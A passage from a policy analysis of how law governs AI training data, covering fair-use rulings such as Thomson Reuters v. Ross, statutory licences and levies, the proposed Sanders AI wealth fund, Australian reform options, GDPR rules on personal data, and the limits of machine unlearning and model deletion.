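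The decision weakens one of the main arguments for free training. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, because the service showed them only judges' words. The copying was an intermediate step, as in the Google case, but Ross still lost because its product competed directly with the source. Madigan (2026) warns generative AI defendants about the decision in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance. The comparison with Ross is closest for a chatbot that answers questions from the news, and much weaker for one that drafts emails.

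However, the court pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI. Thomson Reuters itself had told the court that copying to train other AI systems might be fair use, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The trial judge had gone further than the facts required. Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that he held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough. That holding conflicts with Bartz and Kadrey.

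Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on another ground, the merger doctrine. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the wording, because protecting it would give someone control of the idea. There are few ways to word a headnote on the rule that a contract signed under threat is voidable, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language. The Third Circuit still found the headnotes original enough to protect.

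On December 2, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### The US government's divided position

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a draft report on AI training in May 2025. It expected that noncommercial research would usually be fair use if the model did not reproduce the works. It expected that copying vast numbers of works to produce competing content usually would not be, especially if a company obtained the works illegally. The Office endorsed market dilution as a type of harm, but it advised the government to let the licensing market develop without intervention. The Trump administration tried to dismiss the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the report appeared, and she is contesting the dismissal.

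Giella reports that the White House sided with the companies in its legislative framework of March 2026, but acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It suggested that Congress could let owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, as long as the legislation did not determine when a licence was needed.

On September 1, the Justice Department asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to find that training is fair use, in the combined lawsuits that The New York Times, other publishers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The department argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that a licensing requirement would help foreign rivals. It also warned of the effect on national security, since officials use AI to analyse intelligence. Its lawyers called the market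 dilution theory "deeply flawed", arguing that courts should judge training separately from anything a model later writes. Under this approach, an infringing output could still lead to a lawsuit but would not make the training unlawful.

Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reports that the department dismissed the Copyright Office's contrary view in a footnote, saying the view did not warrant deference. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, found that the filing surprised key government agencies. The New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had taken, and argued that AI companies could pay and still thrive.

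The administration's position is only narrowly consistent. It asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, then urged a court to rule in the companies' favour, though the judge may ignore that advice.

### Small firms, artists and researchers

The Justice Department's main economic argument is that licence fees would leave AI training to a few giant companies and mostly enrich large media outlets, which own the most text. If news publishers charged every developer a flat $200 million, a company with $20 billion of revenue would pay 1% of it, and a startup with $50 million in the bank could not train. A fee based on revenue would avoid this problem, but no law would guarantee one. The department took no position on whether licensing is practical.

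Leaving training free would also treat publishers unequally. The department notes that publishers can still sell access to paywalled or real-time material. A national newspaper with a paywall therefore has something to sell, but a local site that publishes everything openly has already given AI companies what they need.

ICLE is more concerned about the cost of finding owners. Suppose an AI company would pay $1 billion for two billion documents, or 50 cents each. If it cost $5 to identify the owner of each document and agree terms, the company would spend $10 billion on transactions to pay owners $1 billion. Collective licensing has worked for millions of songs, but Sag similarly argues that it cannot extend to billions of web pages.

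Registration would remove much of this cost, so the objection applies more strongly to Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which has no registry. ICLE also predicts that licensing would bias models towards the views of commercially powerful publishers, because independent writers would be missing from the collections on sale. The learnright could create the opposite bias, because a startup that could not afford registered newspapers might train mainly on unregistered blogs and forum posts.

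A training right could also disappoint the artists who are asking for it. An animation studio usually owns the drawings its employees make, so it could train a model on its own archive without anyone's permission and then lay off the animators. The right would even strengthen the studio's position, because competitors without an archive would have to pay for one. Authors also disagree about the law. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Authors Guild is suing in the OpenAI case, while the Authors Alliance supports the defendants.

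Whether researchers would be harmed, as EFF fears, depends on how a court or Congress narrows fair use. If judges held that copying whole works for analysis is not transformative, a historian who searched a million newspaper pages for changes in language would lose protection along with OpenAI. If they held only that companies may not build competing products from other people's work, the historian would still be protected. The Ross decision is the second kind of ruling, and the Copyright Office would also protect noncommercial research. Blackburn's draft would put researchers at greater risk than either, because it has no research exception.

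ICLE proposes regulating what models produce instead of what they are trained on. Creators would get stronger rights against AI output that closely resembles their work, perhaps with a share of the revenue. ICLE compares this to Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploaded videos with copyrighted material. This would help a songwriter whose melody appeared in an AI song, but not a newspaper that lost readers to accurate paraphrases or a romance novelist in a crowded market. A training right is meant to address the newspaper's and the novelist's losses.

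### What an appeals ruling would change

Judge Stein is considering requests from both sides to decide fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling would be the first on the question in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. The losing side will almost certainly appeal. A Second Circuit decision would bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so a rule for the whole country would have to come from the Supreme Court or Congress.

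If the final ruling favoured the AI companies, copyright owners would keep their claims over pirated copies and infringing output but could no longer object to training itself. Campaigners would have a much stronger reason to seek a learnright, but they would have to ask for it openly as a new right, because a bill presented as clarifying fair use would actually reverse the courts. Congress could override the ruling because fair use is part of a statute. Opponents would probably object on constitutional grounds, since the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright's built-in protections for free speech.

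If the AI companies lost, owners could already refuse, and a learnright would add little for any work that a company had to copy. The companies, rather than the owners, would be asking Congress for help, probably through an exception for training or a statutory licence, which would let them use every work for a fixed payment. They would want it quickly because they could face damages for models they had already trained. Owners would need a new right less than they needed agents, registries and protection from competition law, which would let them sell licences in bulk.

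A ruling that left both sides unsatisfied is at least as likely, because courts judge fair use case by case. The Supreme Court might take the Ross case and decide it on the narrow ground that Ross copied a direct competitor, without ruling on chatbots. The Second Circuit might accept training on novels and reject it for news, or base the result on how the company obtained its copies. AI companies and publishers would then both have reason to want a statute, but each would bargain with Congress knowing which of its claims had survived.

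## Paying for training without asking permission

A legislature could let companies train on any work they can lawfully obtain and require them to pay. The companies would gain legal certainty and creators some income, but owners would give up the power to refuse. Such proposals differ mainly in who receives the money. A statutory licence pays the owners of the works, a levy can pay creators as a group, and some taxes on AI would pay the public.

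### Statutory licences

Australian schools already use a statutory licence. Teachers may copy pages from a textbook without asking the publisher, and the school system pays a fee to a collecting society, which gathers royalties for many owners and divides the money among them. If the two sides cannot agree on a fee, the Copyright Tribunal sets it. The Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025) notes that owners cannot refuse a statutory licence, but can choose whether to join a voluntary scheme such as ASCAP's.

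In December 2025, a committee convened by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a similar licence for AI. Every developer would automatically have permission to train on any copyrighted work it had lawfully accessed. It would owe nothing while building a model, but would pay a percentage of its worldwide revenue once it began to earn money. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, which developers or owners could challenge in court. One central organisation would collect the royalties and distribute them to registered owners through the collecting societies for each type of work.

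This would remove most of the cost of finding owners, which ICLE worries about. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a startup with $50 million of revenue would pay $1 million for everything it had lawfully accessed, without having to identify any authors first. The drawback is that the fee is based on worldwide revenue, so if five countries each charged 2%, a company would owe 10% of its revenue. India could avoid this by charging only on Indian sales, but it would collect much less from companies that earn most of their money elsewhere.

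India's proposal appears to have stalled after objections from the US government, creators and technology companies, according to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance of creators' and media groups that opposes such licences. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, argued that the government should first study how the voluntary market for training data was working.

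### Australia's disputed options

In 2026, governments, AI companies and rights holders have argued about this middle position most openly in Australia. The Attorney-General's Department ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to examine paid collective licensing instead. According to the law firm Thomson Geer, one option in the consultation paper was a compulsory licence with a single fee for each category of material, such as music or text.

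AI companies then offered to make yearly payments into a creators' fund in return for an exemption for training (So, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, 2026). The Copyright Agency objected that such a fund would depend on the decisions of future governments. A week later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company would train on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026).

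In September, Senator David Pocock tabled leaked consultation documents that seemed to contradict the promise. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under the first, a quota, an AI company that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected. The second resembles an extended collective licence, a system that Nordic countries have used since the 1960s. An AI company would sign a deal with a collecting society, and the deal would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members.

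The quota would give owners a strong reason to sell cheaply. Suppose the law required 20 deals and 25 publishers each wanted $2 million. Five publishers would get nothing, and the AI company could still use whatever they had left unprotected. So each would rather accept $1 million than be left out, and once one did, the others would have to match its price. Under an extended licence, the society would negotiate for the whole industry and could hold out for a better offer.

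Reports of the options differ. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) lists the quota and a central fund for creators. In a letter the News Media Alliance (2026) published in October, rights holders object to a fund, a quota and an extended licence. The government had released no draft law when the Digital Creators Coalition wrote to Albanese on November 2, so rights holders were opposing measures the government might adopt.

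The research group Good Ancestors has proposed a training permit with a fee paid to the state, plus a separate fund for creators. Its chief executive argues in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* that this would bring investment while avoiding a text-and-data-mining exception. In IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (July 2026), rights holders called the permit an exception "by another name". They have a point, because a company could train on their work without their agreement under either arrangement. The permit differs in charging a fee, but because the fee is separate from the creators' fund, creators would not be guaranteed a share of it.

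In late November, a parliamentary committee found that creators must keep control of their work. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomes the finding.

### Levies paid to collecting societies

Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use and compensate the copyright owners through a levy. Germany introduced the first one in 1965. Makers and importers of recording equipment, and now of phones and memory cards, pay collecting societies a fee for each device and generally pass the cost on to buyers. Nobody records what each buyer copies, so the societies divide the money using evidence such as sales and broadcasts. They often keep part of it for grants, and French law requires them to spend a quarter of it on cultural projects.

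Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, would apply this idea to the output of AI systems. Companies would pay a levy if they offered systems whose text, images or music could replace human work, and collecting societies would use the money to support human creators. Nobody would have to establish what a company had trained on, or where. The levy would cover a chatbot that writes novels but not the model that predicts toxic compounds.

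Christophe Geiger of Luiss University in Rome and Vincenzo Iaia would attach the payment to training instead. The law would permit training and give authors a right to remuneration in return. This is closer to a statutory licence, but its main purpose is to pay creators, who often sign their exclusive rights over to a publisher.

A levy on sales would also reach companies that train abroad. In 2025, the Copyright Agency called for a government-mandated scheme to compensate Australian creators for overseas training, according to Mumbrella's *Call for AI compensation fund in copyright fight*. Australian law requires permission for copying done in Australia, but a company that trains elsewhere can sell its chatbot to Australians without asking creators or paying them.

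The United States has tried a small version. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 stopped copyright owners from suing people who taped music at home and charged makers 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital media. It never raised much money because people began copying music on computers, which the act did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover a portable MP3 player either. Senftleben's levy would face a similar risk if Congress or a European legislature defined the taxable systems by today's products. For example, a definition limited to chatbots could miss a word processor that drafts whole chapters.

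Collecting societies could calculate an output levy from the same sales records as the 3% revenue tax that Dario Amodei suggested. Both would probably make AI products slightly more expensive, and they would affect companies in nearly the same way. The important difference is that the societies would spend the levy on creators, while Congress could spend the tax on anyone.

### Public ownership as payment

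Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, favour a tax because they think it would do most to make the public "a co-owner of AI". Co-ownership is a stronger claim than a royalty because a co-owner shares in the business's growth, while a songwriter who receives a fixed fee gains nothing more if the radio station becomes rich.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would do this through an excise tax that companies pay in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the company's equity. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to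 issue the same number to the public fund. The table shows the effect on a company that later raises money from new investors.

| Share of the company | Before the tax | After the tax | After new investors acquire 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and earlier investors | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Public fund | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| New investors | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Without the matching rule, the founders and the fund would each fall to 45%. The rule protects the public's half but makes it more expensive for the other owners to raise money, which matters for AI companies that rely on outside investors to cover their losses. The fund would also receive half of each class of shares, including any with extra votes, so a founder could not keep control through a special class.

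A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors. Its goals would include worker welfare, public safety and competition, and the directors could pursue them even if that reduced the company's profits. In a post that Leddy quotes, Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warns that the government cannot be neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. The bill tries to limit this problem by barring commissioners from owning AI shares and by letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commission would still sit inside the Treasury, which would have a financial interest in the companies' success.

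Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. If the companies were worth a combined $3 trillion, the fund would hold $1.5 trillion and could pay out $75 billion, or about $220 for each US resident. However, the fund might have little cash to distribute in its early years, because the bill bars payouts that require selling shares and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends.

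#### One justification for two kinds of claim

The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource built from books, songs, journalism, computer code, conversations and other work, and say that a few "oligarchs" have essentially stolen that work. A copyright owner could make the same complaint in court, but the bill would instead impose a tax and give the money to everyone, including people who have never published anything. The argument that models are built on other people's work supports a licence fee for a novelist, and it equally supports Sara Jacobs's claim that workers deserve a share of the profits through a token tax that funds jobs.

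One advantage of a public fund is that it would pay living authors who would get nothing from a licensing scheme. Much of what a model learns comes from forum posts, hotel reviews and works whose copyright has expired. Many of the authors are dead, and the rest are unlikely to register for licensing payments.

However, the argument leaves open how much the public is owed and which country's public should receive it. Many of the writers live outside the United States, and the Sanders fund would pay them nothing. Drug companies and universities also build on accumulated knowledge, and the public normally collects its share through ordinary taxes. Supporters could answer that few industries have copied so much so directly, and that ordinary taxes collect little from companies that report no profit.

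The bill also doesn't match its justification well. A chip maker would have to hand over half of the equity in its AI business even if it copied no novels. A company could train on pirated books and owe nothing if its models used fewer than 10²⁵ computing operations and it had no other covered business. DeHaven objects that the funds of Norway and Alaska, which Sanders treats as precedents, hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. This weakens the comparison with oil but does not rule out a tax, because governments tax many things they do not own.

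#### Data taxes

A data tax would charge companies for the data itself. Ramzanali lists a general data tax, a tax on surveillance data and a tax on data brokers (companies that trade in personal information). Depending on the version, AI developers, online platforms or brokers would pay. A 2021 New York State bill, which did not pass, would have charged companies a monthly sum for each resident whose data they collected, rising to 50 cents for each resident above 10 million.

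A legislature could instead charge developers by the amount of text they train on. At $1 per million tokens, a developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens would owe $15 million. A company with $20 billion in sales could easily afford that, but most universities could not. The rate would also be the same for a prizewinning novel as for spam, so the charge would be a poor measure of what the developer had gained.

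### Losing the power to refuse

Creators' strongest objection to all these schemes is that they would have to accept payment for a use they might want to forbid. The *Open letter* from ARIA, the Australian recording industry's association, demands "the right to say yes or no" as well as payment. Some artists would not sell at any price, for instance because they do not want a machine to imitate them.

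The right to refuse also affects the price that willing sellers can get. According to an opinion article in Startup Daily, News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. If a statutory licence had already permitted the training, OpenAI would have had less reason to pay that much. The Digital Creators Coalition expects the market for voluntary licences to disappear under such a licence. That is probably too strong, because AI companies would still need to buy access to paywalled articles and recent news. But a tribunal would find it harder to set a fair statutory fee with fewer voluntary deals for comparison.

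The Startup Daily article, which proposes extending the schools' licence to AI, replies that direct negotiation is a "dead end" because no AI lab has ever cleared its training data one owner at a time. Screenrights (2025), the society that collects fees when schools copy Australian television and radio programs, supports an extended collective licence because, for small owners, making a deal often costs more than the fee. An illustrator with no prospect of a deal may benefit more from a modest payment than from the right to refuse.

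How much creators would lose under a compulsory payment scheme depends on the rights they have now. If US courts definitively decide that training is fair use, American copyright owners will have no power to refuse, and any compulsory payment will be a gain. Australian owners can already refuse copying in Australia. Rod Sims, the former head of the country's competition regulator, told a meeting of newspaper publishers that AI companies want from Australia what they "cannot get in the USA or elsewhere". That claim is hard to reconcile with the companies' wins in Bartz and Kadrey, but Sims is right that Australia would be giving up a legal protection, whatever American courts decide.

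An extended collective licence would preserve some of owners' power to refuse, because the collecting society could refuse on behalf of its industry. Both leaked Australian options include an opt-out for works with digital protection. In their October letter, rights holders call registries burdensome and technical signals to crawlers unworkable. Even with an opt-out, owners could not protect copies that other people had posted.

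Sims also warned that foreign owners might challenge the Australian options under the country's constitution, which requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. A statutory licence with a fee set by an independent tribunal would be easier to defend than a quota, which could leave many owners unpaid. Shareholders of AI companies might raise a similar objection to the Sanders bill, since they would lose half their stake without compensation.

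Australian opinion seems to favor the creators. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a poll of 1,524 adults in which 78% wanted to keep the permission rule and 9% wanted to remove it. The recording industry released the poll. The reported question offered a choice between permission and no permission, so the poll gives little indication of how people would view a scheme that removed permission but guaranteed payment.

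### Paying for a lawful act

Developers see no reason to pay for training if it is lawful. Defenders of levies can point to private copying, which is lawful in Europe but still carries a charge.

The comparison with private copying levies holds only if training would otherwise need the owner's permission. European legislatures allowed private copying without that permission and used the levy to compensate owners. If training is fair use, US owners never had a right to control it, so a payment would not compensate them for losing one. Congress could still impose a levy, but it would have to justify it like any other tax, for example by the harm to creators' incomes or the need for new work. Senftleben's case for a levy is therefore easier to make in Europe, where the 2019 directive lets owners opt out of commercial text and data mining.

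Thomson Geer reports that some Australian developers also feared a compulsory licence would impose costs on them that foreign rivals do not pay. A charge on training in Australia would have this effect and would encourage companies to train elsewhere. A levy on sales to Australians would apply to local and foreign companies alike, which is a strong reason to prefer it if the purpose is to pay creators.

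### Whose work mattered

A collecting society would have the same trouble as a learnright agent in dividing the money, because it could not reliably tell which works had improved a model's answers. If it paid an equal sum for each work, people who used AI to produce thousands of books could collect thousands of payments.

Supporters of levies can reply that imprecise payments have been accepted before, since societies share out the money from phone levies without knowing which songs each owner copied. Societies could also spend more of the money on grants, pensions and new work, and stop trying to measure influence. That would make the payment less like a royalty and more like arts funding, with committees deciding who deserved it.

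Foreign works make this choice harder. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund reserved for Australians would break the country's trade agreement with the United States, which requires Australia to treat American owners equally. If Australia paid all owners equally, most of the money for English-language text would probably go abroad, because Australians wrote only a small part of it. A government that wants to support its own writers could avoid this by funding them from general taxation, but then their income would depend on each year's budget instead of on how much their work is used.

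## Restricting training on personal data

Much of the text that AI companies collect is about people who did not write it. A court report names a witness, a parish website lists its choir members, and a woman on a public forum describes her sister's depression. Copyright gives the sister no say over the post, because she did not write it and nobody owns the facts of her illness. She does have a say under data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if the information is public, unoriginal or false.

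The sister has rights against anyone who processes this information, including companies that get it from another company. She does not own it, so she cannot sell it outright as a novelist can sell a copyright. Each company needs one of the regulation's six lawful bases for processing it, such as her consent, a contract with her or a legal duty. She can object to some uses and, in some circumstances, demand erasure. Her rights end when she dies, whereas copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

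### Training on public posts under the GDPR

A developer that wants to train a chatbot on ten million public forum posts, including the one about the sister, cannot easily ask everyone for consent. It would probably rely on the legal ground called legitimate interest, which lets a company process personal data for its own purposes if people's rights do not outweigh those purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national regulators, explained how to apply this ground to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

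The developer must name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. Building an assistant that answers users' questions qualifies, but collecting posts in case they prove useful does not. The EDPB lists the EU's copyright directive among the laws that bear on lawfulness, so a developer that ignored a publisher's opt-out might fail the privacy test too.

The developer must also need the personal data. If a model trained without it would work just as well, the developer fails the test. The maker of a spelling corrector could probably train it on posts stripped of names, but the maker of a general chatbot has a better argument for needing personal data, since the chatbot's users will ask about real people.

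Finally, the developer weighs its interest against those of the people in the posts. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect, given the forum's privacy settings, their relationship with the developer and whether they knew the post existed. A woman who posts under her own name on a public site might expect strangers to read it, but a sister she mentions may not know about the post. If these people's interests outweigh the developer's, it can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires and weigh the interests again.

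The developer must tell people what it is doing with their data. A social network can put a message in its app, but a developer that copies a forum cannot reach most of the people named there. Under the GDPR, it does not have to contact them individually if that would take disproportionate effort, although the EDPB reads this exception strictly. The sister will probably never see a notice on the developer's website.

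If she does see it, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the developer must stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override hers. The EU's copyright opt-out is stronger in this respect, because an owner can use it without giving a reason.

### Whether the finished model holds personal data

These duties clearly apply to the dataset, but regulators have disagreed about whether they apply to the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relationships between tokens. On that view, the sister could have the post removed from the dataset but would have no claim over the model.

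The EDPB decided that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model and an insignificant risk that the model could reveal it in answer to a question. A regulator should expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can use than for one that only a company's employees can use. A model that imitates a particular person's voice can never be anonymous.

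The EDPB suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters. ICLE relies on this ratio to argue that models retain little of what they process, but the ratio is only an average. A model might retain nothing about people who are rarely mentioned and still fail the EDPB's anonymity test because it holds the birth date of someone whose biography appears on thousands of pages.

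The result also affects companies that build on someone else's model. If personal data remains in the parameters, a bank that uses the model for customer service should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. This gives developers a reason to anonymise their models, but it could leave people with no claim over a model that a company built unlawfully from their posts.

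### Meta in Cologne and OpenAI in Rome

Meta planned to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from May 27, 2025. It justified this by its economic interest in developing a conversational assistant (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A German consumer association sought an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on May 23.

According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court mainly considered the consequences of training and users' expectations. The posts were already public, so training on them disclosed nothing new. Meta had reduced the remaining risks by de-identifying the data and letting users keep their posts out of the training data. Someone who posted in 2012 could hardly have expected AI training, and the court distinguished older posts from newer ones, but it still found that Meta's interest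 prevailed.

The ruling gives the least protection to people like the sister, who has published nothing herself. The GDPR generally forbids the use of data about health, religion and similar matters, except for information that people have clearly made public themselves. The court applied this exception to users who post about themselves. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought the ban would protect a third person only after that person asked for removal, so the sister would have to find the post first. The judges were not entirely sure of this point, and Digital Policy Alert describes the whole ruling as a preliminary assessment. The association could still bring a full case.

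Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because it found that the company had not identified a lawful basis for training ChatGPT. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary during the investigation, and a company with its main European base in Ireland generally answers to the Irish regulator. The court held that the Italian authority had therefore lost jurisdiction before issuing the fine, PPC Land reports. The fine was the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

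The Irish regulator could now take up the question. Judging by its record, companies have little to fear from it in the short run. PPC Land cites a privacy group's estimate that the regulator had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued to major companies, with billions under appeal. Canadian regulators did rule on the substance in May 2026, finding that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

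### The EU's plan to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest as their lawful basis for using personal data when they develop or run AI. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the article on condition that lawmakers added safeguards. The Council, which represents the member states, at first opposed it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. On October 21 the Council reversed its position and restored the rule as Article 88 bis.

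Under the Council's text, a company would not need consent to train on personal data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many companies already rely on legitimate interest and that the weighing of interests would remain. The right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its lawful basis. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the text "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically put companies' interests above people's rights. noyb's claim goes further than the rule Cornelißen describes, but a company could pass the weighing of interests more easily once the law named AI training as a legitimate purpose.

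The Council would allow sensitive data in a training set only if the company had collected it incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Information about a person's depression, for example, could therefore stay in the parameters as long as no answer revealed it. Developers of open-weight models would struggle to comply because anyone can download the parameters.

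Another new article concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. If a hospital gave an AI company coded records and kept the key, the records would not count as personal data for the company, provided it could not identify the patients.

None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. He reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text and Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects first.

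### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The United States has no general federal law on personal data. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S. 2367), which would let people sue anyone who used their "covered data" without "express, prior consent". Such use would include training a generative AI system that the provider sells, licenses or otherwise uses, and generating content that imitates a person's data or substantially derives from it.

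Consent would have to be a clear act, made in advance and for the specific use. A social network could not require consent for an account unless the use was reasonably necessary to run the service. If the network wanted to pass posts to another company, it would have to name that company in a notice separate from its privacy policy, and a link would not be enough.

The bill's definition of covered data includes both any information that someone could reasonably link to a person and any copyrighted material that an individual has generated, whether or not its owner has registered the copyright. The forum post would qualify on both grounds because one sister wrote it and it describes the other, so a developer would need consent from both. For a wedding photograph, the developer would need consent from the photographer and every guest whom a viewer could identify.

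Only individuals could sue, so a newspaper company apparently could not. The journalist who wrote an article might be able to, even if the company owned the copyright, because the definition depends on who generated the work. A learnright would instead belong to the copyright owner.

A successful claimant would receive the largest of the actual loss, three times the defendant's profit from the data, or $1,000. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees. The bill would also void contract terms that force people into arbitration or out of class actions. A successful class of one million people would be entitled to at least $1 billion, enough to make most developers avoid any text whose authors they could not identify.

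The bill defines covered data so broadly that it would apply well beyond AI. The bill has no exception for research, journalism or public facts. Read literally, it would require Hawley's consent before a chatbot stated that he was a senator, or before a newspaper used records of his finances. American courts treat the publication of information as protected speech, so they would probably strike down or narrow this part. Congress has not passed the bill.

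### Removing a person from a trained model

A company can easily delete a forum post from a dataset once it has found every copy, but removing the post's effect on a trained model is much harder because each post slightly changes very many parameters. For this reason, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right to object as largely theoretical after training.

#### Retraining

The only sure way to remove a post's influence from a model is to train the model again without the post. If a training run cost $100 million, a company that retrained after each of 1,000 deletion requests in a year would spend $100 billion. It could instead leave the posts out of its next model, but they would still affect the old one, and copies of an open-weight model could circulate indefinitely.

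Engineers can divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. However, 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the text generally perform worse than one trained on all of it, so this method is a poor fit for large language models.

#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. It takes far less computing than retraining, but may hide the information rather than remove it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on news and books and reported in 2025 that models which kept their general ability still retained 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter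 in four bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources needed to run them, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely undid it.

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also found that a little further training, even on loosely related text, could restore unlearned material. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model. A company that keeps its parameters private has more control, but it would still have to check each version it compressed or retrained.

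The effects of filtering text out before training seem to last longer. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the knowledge. Removing one person is a different task, because the person's name may appear in text on any subject. Still, the result suggests that an objection is much more effective before training than after it, so early notice is important.

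#### Output filters

A filter blocks certain answers without changing the model. It works immediately, but it can block too much. In late 2024 ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI said was because one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it, and a user may get round it by describing the person instead. The EDPB notes that such measures may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting the data.

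A filter can still help when erasing personal data cannot. In 2025, a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had invented a story that he had murdered two of his sons. There was no record of the murders to delete, so removing his data from the training set might not have prevented the story.

#### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, though only fairly small ones. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A year later it gave a similar order to the weight-loss company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data without their parents' consent. European regulators can also order companies to erase models, but the EDPB expects them to act proportionately.

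No regulator appears to have ordered the deletion of a leading language model. A regulator that did so would have to justify ending a service for many millions of people because of data about some of them. In the Bartz settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but kept its models. The threat of deletion may have more effect on a company that has not yet released a model, since the company would lose its investment but few customers would lose a service.

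### Who gains from a consent rule

Requiring consent would protect the sister without her having to find the post, read a notice or explain her situation. It would also put the burden on companies to ask, rather than on millions of people to object. The main argument against it is that few developers could comply. Noerr, a German law firm, calls consent barely workable for AI training and favours legitimate interest with a right to object.

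Large platforms would cope best with a consent requirement. A social network with 200 million users would still have the posts of 10 million people if only 5% agreed, and could keep asking the rest. A startup has no users to ask. It might buy data from the network, but S. 2367 would require the network to have named the startup when asking users for consent, so a company founded in 2028 could not buy data based on consents given in 2027.

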